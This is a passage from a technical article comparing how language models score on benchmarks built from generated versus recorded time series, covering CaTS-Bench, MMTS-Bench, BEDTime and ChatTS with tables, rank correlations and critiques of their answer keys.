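with negative results set to 0. A value near 1 means that the remainder is small in comparison. In the 60-step series from earlier, the trend has a variance of 75, the cycle 32 and the noise 4. Without the spike, the strengths would be about 0.95 and 0.89. The spike belongs to the remainder and raises its variance to about 14.2, which lowers the strengths to 0.84 and 0.69.

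A series with no spike but with noise of standard deviation 3.8 would have the same two strengths. It would occupy the same point in this space, even though only the series with the spike needs a description that mentions one. Adding a coordinate for extreme values would separate the two, but any finite list of features omits something. Most lists leave out the units, the reason for a gap and the cause of an event. Series that are close in feature space therefore have similar computed properties, but a model may not find them equally hard to describe.

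A generated set can also cover many types of series without matching how common each type is in recorded data. Kang and colleagues aim for diversity, which is useful for finding the kinds of series on which a method fails. But if a type of series makes up 1% of hospital data and 20% of a diverse generated set, the average score on that set won't predict the average in the hospital unless the researcher weights the results by how common each type is there. *Forecasting large collections of time series* (2023), a review of forecasting methods that use such features, also points out that nobody can simulate a set of series that covers all possible ones.

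More realistic series can also make the answer key less useful. A researcher can tune the parameters of a mixture autoregressive model to produce series with chosen values of the computed features, such as a strong trend. But these parameters, like those of a random-walk trend, don't determine whether a particular series rises or where it turns, so a program has to compute those answers after the series is generated.

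### Recorded benchmarks also have wrong answers

Recorded benchmarks can also be flawed, so it would be unfair to compare generated ones with an ideal. Research on anomaly detection, the task of finding unusual stretches of a series, has relied heavily on recorded data from organisations such as Yahoo and NASA. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the most popular collections and found that most of the series had at least one of four flaws. They concluded that much of the field's apparent progress may be an illusion.

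The 2024 survey *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* found single time steps labelled "normal" between two anomalous ones, which may be labelling mistakes. It also found that in some datasets the anomalies come at the end of the series, so a program can raise its score by always marking the last steps as anomalous. According to the survey, this placement may partly reflect reality, because machines usually run normally before they fail.

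In one dataset, a single anomaly of about 34,900 steps accounts for roughly 65% of all anomalous steps. Under a common scoring practice called point adjustment, a program that flags any one step of an anomalous stretch gets credit for the whole stretch, so flagging one step of this anomaly by chance would give a recall of roughly 65%. *PaAno* (2026), which proposes a new detection method, drops point adjustment for this reason and uses TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark with corrected labels. It also notes that some steps labelled as anomalies in older benchmarks are indistinguishable from normal data. Noise can also hide a spike in a generated series, but there the researcher can calculate how often this happens.

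### How CaTS-Bench made its answer key

CaTS-Bench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, tests descriptions of recorded series from 11 sources, including border crossings, crime in Los Angeles, COVID-19 cases and supermarket sales. A program cuts a stretch from each series and adds the units, place and dates that generated series usually lack. To keep test data out of training, the benchmark takes training stretches from the first 80% of each series and test stretches from the last 20%.

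The main test set has 1,746 captions. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, drafted them, and two of the paper's authors rewrote them. The set covers 10 of the 11 domains because air quality has no rewritten captions. Many of its series are very short, averaging 5 steps for population data and 3.6 for road injuries, which leaves little pattern to describe.

The amount of human wording in the captions varies greatly by domain. Zhou and colleagues measured the changes with the word error rate, which is the number of words added, removed or replaced divided by the length of the original text. The rate averaged 0.60 over the ten domains, with a high of 0.94 for border crossings and a low of 0.13, or about one change for every eight words, for road injuries. The language models therefore wrote most of the road-injury captions, and a model might match them partly because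 it writes in a similar style.

The benchmark also has a larger set of captions written by Gemini 2.0 Flash alone, mainly for training. Zhou and colleagues checked about 2,900 statements about statistics and trends in these captions against the data and found 98.6% of them correct. Gemini's prompt included precomputed statistics and background information. In a separate test, 49 of 50 captions were correct with this information and 5 of 50 without it.

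This check covered the machine-written captions, not the rewritten ones. It searched for keywords such as "mean" and "peak", so it could miss errors phrased in other words. A caption could also pass while leaving out the most noticeable feature of a series, because the check tested only what the caption stated.

In another check, 35 people each read 11 captions and tried to tell the human-rewritten ones from Gemini's. They were right 41.1% of the time, which Zhou and colleagues describe as close to chance. But if the 385 judgements were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a result below 45%. The participants seem to have noticed some difference between the two kinds of caption but mistaken which was which.

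Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ranking of models depends on Gemini's style. They had three other language models reword Gemini's captions for four domains without changing the facts, and scored six models against each version. The new rankings were similar to the original ones, with an average correlation of 0.93. A model's rank is therefore unlikely to be due mainly to sounding like Gemini, but the experiment didn't test whether the captions mention the right things.

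The two editors also followed a rule against speculation, removing any causal claim that the series and its background information did not support. This makes the captions safer to use as correct answers. But a reader who sees that border crossings fell sharply will probably want to know why, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can explain it.

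## How scores on generated and recorded series compare

Several groups have tested the same models on both generated and recorded series. Readers can use their results to check directly how well one score predicts the other, although the questions often differ too.

### What a failure or a success should predict

The usual reason for testing on generated series is that recorded ones require the same abilities and more. Sen and colleagues compare describing a simple series to adding numbers, which a model should be able to do before it attempts harder mathematics. Yin and colleagues built MMTS-Bench on the similar hypothesis that weaknesses in basic analysis lead to errors in higher-level reasoning. If this is right, failure on generated series would predict failure on recorded ones, since a model that can't find a cycle in a clean series won't find one in a messy series either. Success would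 predict much less, because a model that finds a cycle in a clean series may still miss one among gaps, faults or overlapping patterns.

Within a single generator, clean series are easier than noisy ones. SUSHI's series fall into seven classes, from clean curves to noisy ones, and all 17 combinations of model and input in BEDTime were more accurate on the clean class than on the noisy one. GPT-4o's accuracy on true/false questions fell from 98% on clean series to 49% on noisy ones when it was given the numbers, but only from 99% to 92% when it was given plots. Qwen2.5-14B answered only 68% of the true/false questions about clean series correctly, so Sen and colleagues are too generous to some models when they conclude that every model can handle the basic patterns.

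A recorded series can still be easier to describe than a generated one if the model is told what the series measures. Hourly traffic, for example, usually has a 24-hour cycle, so the model only has to check for it, whereas in a generated series it has to find the cycle from the numbers alone. A model could therefore fail on the generated series and still describe the traffic correctly.

Results from MMTS-Bench fit this objection. GPT-4o, given the series as numbers, correctly answered 36% of the multiple-choice questions about cycles in generated series and 61% of those about cycles in recorded ones. But Qwen2.5-32B, given only the questions, got 23% and 40% right. Much of the gap may therefore exist because the questions about recorded series are easier to guess, and we can't tell how much comes from familiar patterns.

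A model can also fail on generated series for reasons unrelated to the patterns. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 24% of the four-option questions about the generated SUSHI series, which is about the rate expected from guessing, but 78% of those about newborns' recorded heart rates. Each SUSHI series has 2,048 values, compared with 300 in each heart-rate series, and the model gave no usable answer to 27% of the SUSHI questions. A low score on generated series predicts failure on recorded series only if its cause is also present in the recorded series.

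### Ten models on MMTS-Bench

Yin and colleagues report their main results for ten models from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered multiple-choice and two-option questions about generated series (the Base part of the benchmark) and recorded series (the InWild part). InWild has 1,084 questions about traffic, computer clusters, climate, economics and health. ChatTS and ITFormer are time-series language models, and the other eight models received the numbers as text.

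| Model | Generated | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 51% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 68% |
| Kimi K2 | 45% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 41% | 61% |
| ChatTS | 39% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 44% |
| ITFormer | 31% | 33% |

The two columns rank the models almost identically. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is

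ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (10 × 99) ≈ 0.99

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Only ChatTS and Qwen2.5-14B change places.

The choice of models partly explains the high correlation, since almost any test would rank GPT-5 above a model with 7 billion parameters. But the top six models also rank in the same order on generated and recorded series, even though their scores on generated series span only 10 points. Across the 23 combinations of model, input and reasoning setting in the full results that have scores on both parts, the correlation is about 0.91. Kimi K2 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning both scored 45% on generated series, but 63% and 56% respectively on recorded ones.

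The largest exception among the 23 is GPT-4o with plots, which scored highest on generated series (55%) but only ninth highest on recorded series (59%). Giving GPT-4o plots instead of numbers raised its score by 13 points on generated series but lowered it by 3 on recorded ones. A developer who used the generated series to choose between plots and numbers would have made the wrong choice for the recorded ones. The length of the series may be one reason for the difference, because a short list of numbers is easier to read than a long one. The generated series have 128 to 2,048 steps, whereas many of the recorded ones are much shorter, such as hospital series of 36 to 72 months.

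### Why the recorded questions were easier

All ten models scored higher on recorded series, even though these contain much that generators leave out. The questions also differ between the two parts of MMTS-Bench. Some questions about the generated series in Base concern a trend or cycle that noise almost hides, because the components have random weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions about the recorded series in InWild from features it had already described, so they are less likely to concern a feature that nobody could see.

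Qwen2.5-32B's scores support this explanation. Seeing the series raised its accuracy by 19 points on InWild, from 34% to 53%, but by only 5 points on Base. Either the model is much worse at reading generated series, or many of the Base questions are close to unanswerable. Knowing the best possible score on Base would help decide between the two.

The size of the gap is also uncertain because the paper gives two sets of scores for Base. In an appendix on statistical reliability, GPT-4o scores 56% instead of the 42% in the main results, DeepSeek V3 54% instead of 41%, and Qwen2.5-32B 47% instead of 35%. Their InWild scores there differ from the main results by only about a point. If the higher Base scores are correct, these models did 5 to 8 points better on recorded series, not 18 to 20. Yin and colleagues mention taking a majority vote over several answers, but that would not explain why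 only the scores on generated series rose so much. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the gap because it is nearly the same in both sets.

Experts answered 67% of the questions about recorded series (InWild) correctly, a lower score than GPT-5's, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 76% when it received both numbers and plots. On questions about trends, the experts scored 59% and Gemini 86%. The answer key may follow the precomputed statistics that Claude received more closely than what a person sees on a plot, which would favour models that calculate. A high score on recorded series would then partly measure agreement with another language model's interpretation of them.

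Other benchmarks show the opposite gap. In the TimeBraid comparison, for instance, GPT-5.4 did far better on the generated series of *TimeSeriesExam* than on the recorded series of TemporalBench. Scores on recorded series also differ between benchmarks. GPT-5 had the best average, 51.5%, on the exams that Gwiazda and colleagues' system produced about heart signals, finance and weather. That is about 20 points below GPT-5's InWild score, a gap as large as that between the generated and recorded parts of MMTS-Bench.

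### The same questions about five datasets

BEDTime is better suited to comparing levels of difficulty because it uses the same question formats for every dataset. The 2026 version adds the newer models GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini with plots as input, the strongest combination overall. The wrong descriptions come from the series that differ most from the correct one, as measured by dynamic time warping.

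| Dataset | Kind | Steps | True/false | One of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices (TRUCE) | Recorded | 12 | 79% | 73% |
| Newborns' heart rates | Recorded | 300 | 69% | 98% |
| Short patterns (TRUCE) | Generated | 12 | 88% | 88% |
| Series from Fons and colleagues | Generated | 24–150 | 90% | 84% |
| SUSHI | Generated | 2,048 | 97% | 98% |

On the true/false questions, both recorded datasets were harder than all three generated ones. GPT-5.4-mini was almost perfect on SUSHI but got nearly a third of the heart-rate questions wrong. This fits the original argument that success on generated series doesn't guarantee success on recorded ones.

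The heart rates were the hardest dataset for true/false questions, but for four-option questions they were nearly tied with SUSHI as the easiest. In their conference slides, Sen and colleagues write that even the best models fall short "especially on noisy real-world data", which doesn't fit the 98%.

The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. In the true/false test, the model must judge whether the description "precisely matches" the series. A strict model could reject a correct but rough human description and still choose it as the best of four. The 69% would then reflect the model's strictness more than its ability to read heart rates. Publishing separate accuracies for true and false descriptions would settle this, because an overly strict model would make most of its errors on the true ones.

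The two TRUCE datasets allow the fairest comparison because both have 12 steps per series and come from the same researchers. On true/false questions, 14 of the 17 combinations of model and input were more accurate on the generated series. GPT-5.4-mini was 9 points more accurate on the generated series with plots and 19 points more accurate with numbers. However, each generated series contains exactly one pattern, while a stock price can rise, dip and recover within 12 weeks. A short caption that mentions only the dip is harder to judge than one that describes the whole series.

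How well one dataset predicts the ranking of models on another is a separate matter. These are the rank correlations for true/false accuracy across the 17 combinations:

| Pair of datasets | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| SUSHI and stock prices | 0.86 |
| SUSHI and heart rates | 0.86 |
| Stock prices and heart rates | 0.67 |

Model rankings on SUSHI, the generated dataset, predict the rankings on each recorded dataset better than the recorded datasets predict each other's. A single model, Phi-3.5-vision, accounts for much of the disagreement between the recorded datasets, because it ranked fourth on stock prices and fifteenth on heart rates. Even so, a benchmark of recorded series isn't necessarily the best evidence of how models will rank on other recorded series. A hospital that wants descriptions of heart rates would have learned more about the ranking of these models from SUSHI than from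 stock prices.

All of these comparisons test whether a model can recognise a description. Sen and colleagues published scores for free descriptions only on SUSHI, so BEDTime can't show whether a model that describes generated series well also describes recorded ones well, which most users would want to know. On SUSHI, the text from GPT-5.4-mini with plots entailed the stored caption in 58% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Neither MMTS-Bench nor BEDTime includes the strongest models of late 2026.

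### A model trained only on generated series

ChatTS's developers built it by training Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary language model, exclusively on generated series, so comparing the two models shows what that training adds. On MMTS-Bench, ChatTS scored higher than the original model on generated series (39% to 35%) but lower on recorded ones (50% to 53%). ChatTS may therefore have learned habits that help on generated series but not on recorded ones.

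Each of these differences is small. The earlier formula for two models that answer the same questions gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the 568 choice questions in Base and 3 points for InWild. The difference between the models changes by 7 points from one part to the other, which is more than the 5-point margin for that change. But many Base questions share a template, so the true margin is larger.

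The reversal also varies by feature. ChatTS was particularly good at measuring cycles in generated series, coming within 10% of the correct number in 43% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so slightly less often, and the original Qwen model never did. Cycles were also the only feature on which ChatTS beat Qwen on recorded series, scoring 61% to Qwen's 55%. It trailed Qwen most on questions about noise, scoring 53% to Qwen's 73%. Judging from the published averages, InWild has roughly 70 questions per feature, so the gap on noise is probably real, but the lead on cycles could be chance.

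ITFormer's developers trained it on aircraft-engine data, which Yin and colleagues classify as real-world. It scored 33% on InWild, compared with 44% for Qwen2.5-7B, a general model without such training. Training on one narrow set of series and questions can thus hurt performance even when the series don't come from a simple formula.

At first sight, BEDTime shows a much stronger reversal. The table compares ChatTS with Qwen2.5-14B on the same questions as before. This Qwen model is a version for long inputs, so it isn't exactly the model ChatTS was trained from.

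| Dataset | Kind | True/false: ChatTS | True/false: Qwen | One of four: ChatTS | One of four: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUSHI | Generated | 78% | 51% | 60% | 45% |
| Series from Fons and colleagues | Generated | 77% | 59% | 65% | 53% |
| Short patterns | Generated | 60% | 72% | 59% | 68% |
| Stock prices | Recorded | 42% | 61% | 41% | 53% |
| Heart rates | Recorded | 55% | 54% | 82% | 81% |

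ChatTS leads by 27 points on SUSHI and trails by 19 on the stock prices, but the series in these two datasets differ greatly in length, and ChatTS trained on series of 64 to 1,024 steps. It already trails by 13 points on the short generated patterns, which have 12 steps like the stock prices. Changing from generated to recorded series of the same length therefore accounts for only about 6 points of the 46-point swing.

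Results on MMTS-Bench also hint that series length affects scores. In one of its tasks on recorded data, a model has to find which of four series most resembles a smoothed version of another. ChatTS got 40% of all these questions right, but 57% of those with series of 64 to 1,024 steps, the lengths it was trained on. That is close to the 61% that Qwen2.5-14B scored over all lengths.

Length doesn't fully explain the results, because ChatTS is only level with Qwen on the heart-rate series, whose lengths are well within its training range. The reason may be that people wrote the heart-rate descriptions, sometimes using medical terms, while the descriptions for SUSHI and for the series from Fons and colleagues follow a fixed set of features, like the text ChatTS trained on. The choice of wrong options also matters. On the four-option questions about stock prices, ChatTS trails Qwen with two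 of the four kinds of wrong option and leads with the other two.

The answer format may also affect scores. ChatTS scored 42% on true/false questions about stock prices, which is below the guessing rate, so some of its errors may be unusable answers rather than misreadings of the series.

### The case that the training does transfer

*ChatTS*, the paper that introduced the model, reports far better results on recorded data. Its recorded test set has 525 questions about computer systems, weather and other monitored data, which the researchers collected and labelled by hand. A second test set has 1,616 questions about series from the same generator as the training data. Both ask about trends, cycles, noise, local events such as spikes, and relationships between series. These are the F1 scores for naming features, averaged over the tasks:

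| Model | Input | Recorded | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatTS | Raw series | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | Plots | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | Numbers | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Numbers | 0.46 | 0.34 |

ChatTS outscored its original model by 0.52 on generated series and by 0.43 on recorded ones, so its lead on recorded series was about four fifths as large. On numerical questions about recorded series, such as the size of a spike, ChatTS scored 0.79 and GPT-4o with plots scored 0.44, where the score is 1 minus the relative error.

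This seems to contradict Yin and colleagues, who found ChatTS slightly worse than Qwen on recorded data. The most likely explanation is that only *ChatTS* kept the type of question the same. Its recorded test uses the same tasks and much the same vocabulary as the model's training. It asks, for example, whether a metric has "no periodic fluctuation" or "periodic fluctuation", and which kinds of local change the metric contains. The generator has 19 types of local change, with names such as "upward convex", and a model not trained on these names may detect the shape but label it differently. ChatTS's lead over Qwen was 0.76 for local changes but only 0.22 for trends, whose names are more obvious.

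Both studies include questions called "causal reasoning", but the results depend heavily on the test. On recorded series, ChatTS scored 80% and Qwen 35% in the ChatTS researchers' test, but 49% and 48% in Yin and colleagues' test. The first test asks for the most likely cause of what a single series shows, such as a software update that disrupted a few requests. The second asks about causal or delayed relationships between series. Both tests use recorded data and the same two models, so the distinction between generated and recorded series can't alone explain the difference in results.

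Familiar vocabulary isn't the whole explanation either. The ChatTS researchers trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5-14B on the same questions and answers, with the series written out as numbers. It would have learned the same names for features, but it did significantly worse overall than ChatTS. A larger text-only model, with 32 billion parameters, didn't match ChatTS after the same training. The component that reads the raw series therefore seems to help on these tasks, although Yin and colleagues found that changing the design of such a component made little difference on their own tasks.

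The type of generator also matters. In another experiment, the researchers replaced their training data with the scenarios and series that GPT-4 had written for *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*. The resulting model was significantly worse at naming and measuring features, especially local changes. This suggests that exact labels help in training, but the test again used the vocabulary of the researchers' own generator, which gave their data an advantage.

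ChatTS's advantage on noise in generated series didn't carry over to recorded ones. On generated series, ChatTS scored 0.93 and GPT-4o with plots scored 0.61. On recorded series, ChatTS scored 0.86 and GPT-4o-mini, reading numbers, scored 0.95. The recorded scores appear to be fractions of 42 questions, so the gap of four answers could be chance. If most of the recorded series are noisy, unbalanced answers may also explain the weaker models' high scores.

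The paper also presents individual cases, including a recorded traffic series with an event unlike those in training. ChatTS generated the label "Convex-Shaped Elevation" for the event and described a gradual rise followed by a sharper fall. This shows that the model isn't limited to repeating its training labels, but one chosen example can't show how often it succeeds. The researchers write that a comprehensive evaluation needs more labelled real-world data.

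A researcher could test whether ChatTS's training transfers to recorded series in general by asking ChatTS and Qwen about the same recorded series twice, once in the vocabulary used in training and once in ordinary words. If ChatTS's lead disappeared in ordinary words, it would come mostly from familiarity with the training vocabulary. The researcher could then repeat the test on generated series of equal length to see how much the scores also depend on whether the series are generated or recorded.

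### Models that use analysis tools

*ChatTS* also tests versions of GPT-4o that can call programs to look up values, separate trend from cycle or search for anomalies. Compared with reading the numbers directly, using these tools raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.37 to 0.49 on generated series but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.39 on recorded series. Plots had a similar effect on MMTS-Bench, raising scores on generated series and lowering them on recorded ones. The tools made little difference to GPT-4o-mini on either kind of series.

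Poor tools are one possible cause, and generated series let researchers measure their effect. Because the researchers knew the correct labels, they could build "perfect tools" that always return the right answer, then lower the tools' accuracy by a chosen amount. The model's performance was very sensitive to tool accuracy between 90% and 100%. With perfect tools, the model slightly outperformed ChatTS on questions about single series but still trailed it on questions about several series. Its most common mistake was calling the wrong tool, such as a classifier when it needed the position of a spike. When the researchers excluded those cases, accuracy exceeded 95%.

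A tool can be less accurate on recorded series than on generated ones, even if the language model using it is equally capable on both. Many programs for finding cycles assume a fixed period, which a generator can guarantee but a recorded series may not have. If such a program is always right on generated series but right nine times out of ten on recorded ones, the model's descriptions of recorded series could be much less accurate.
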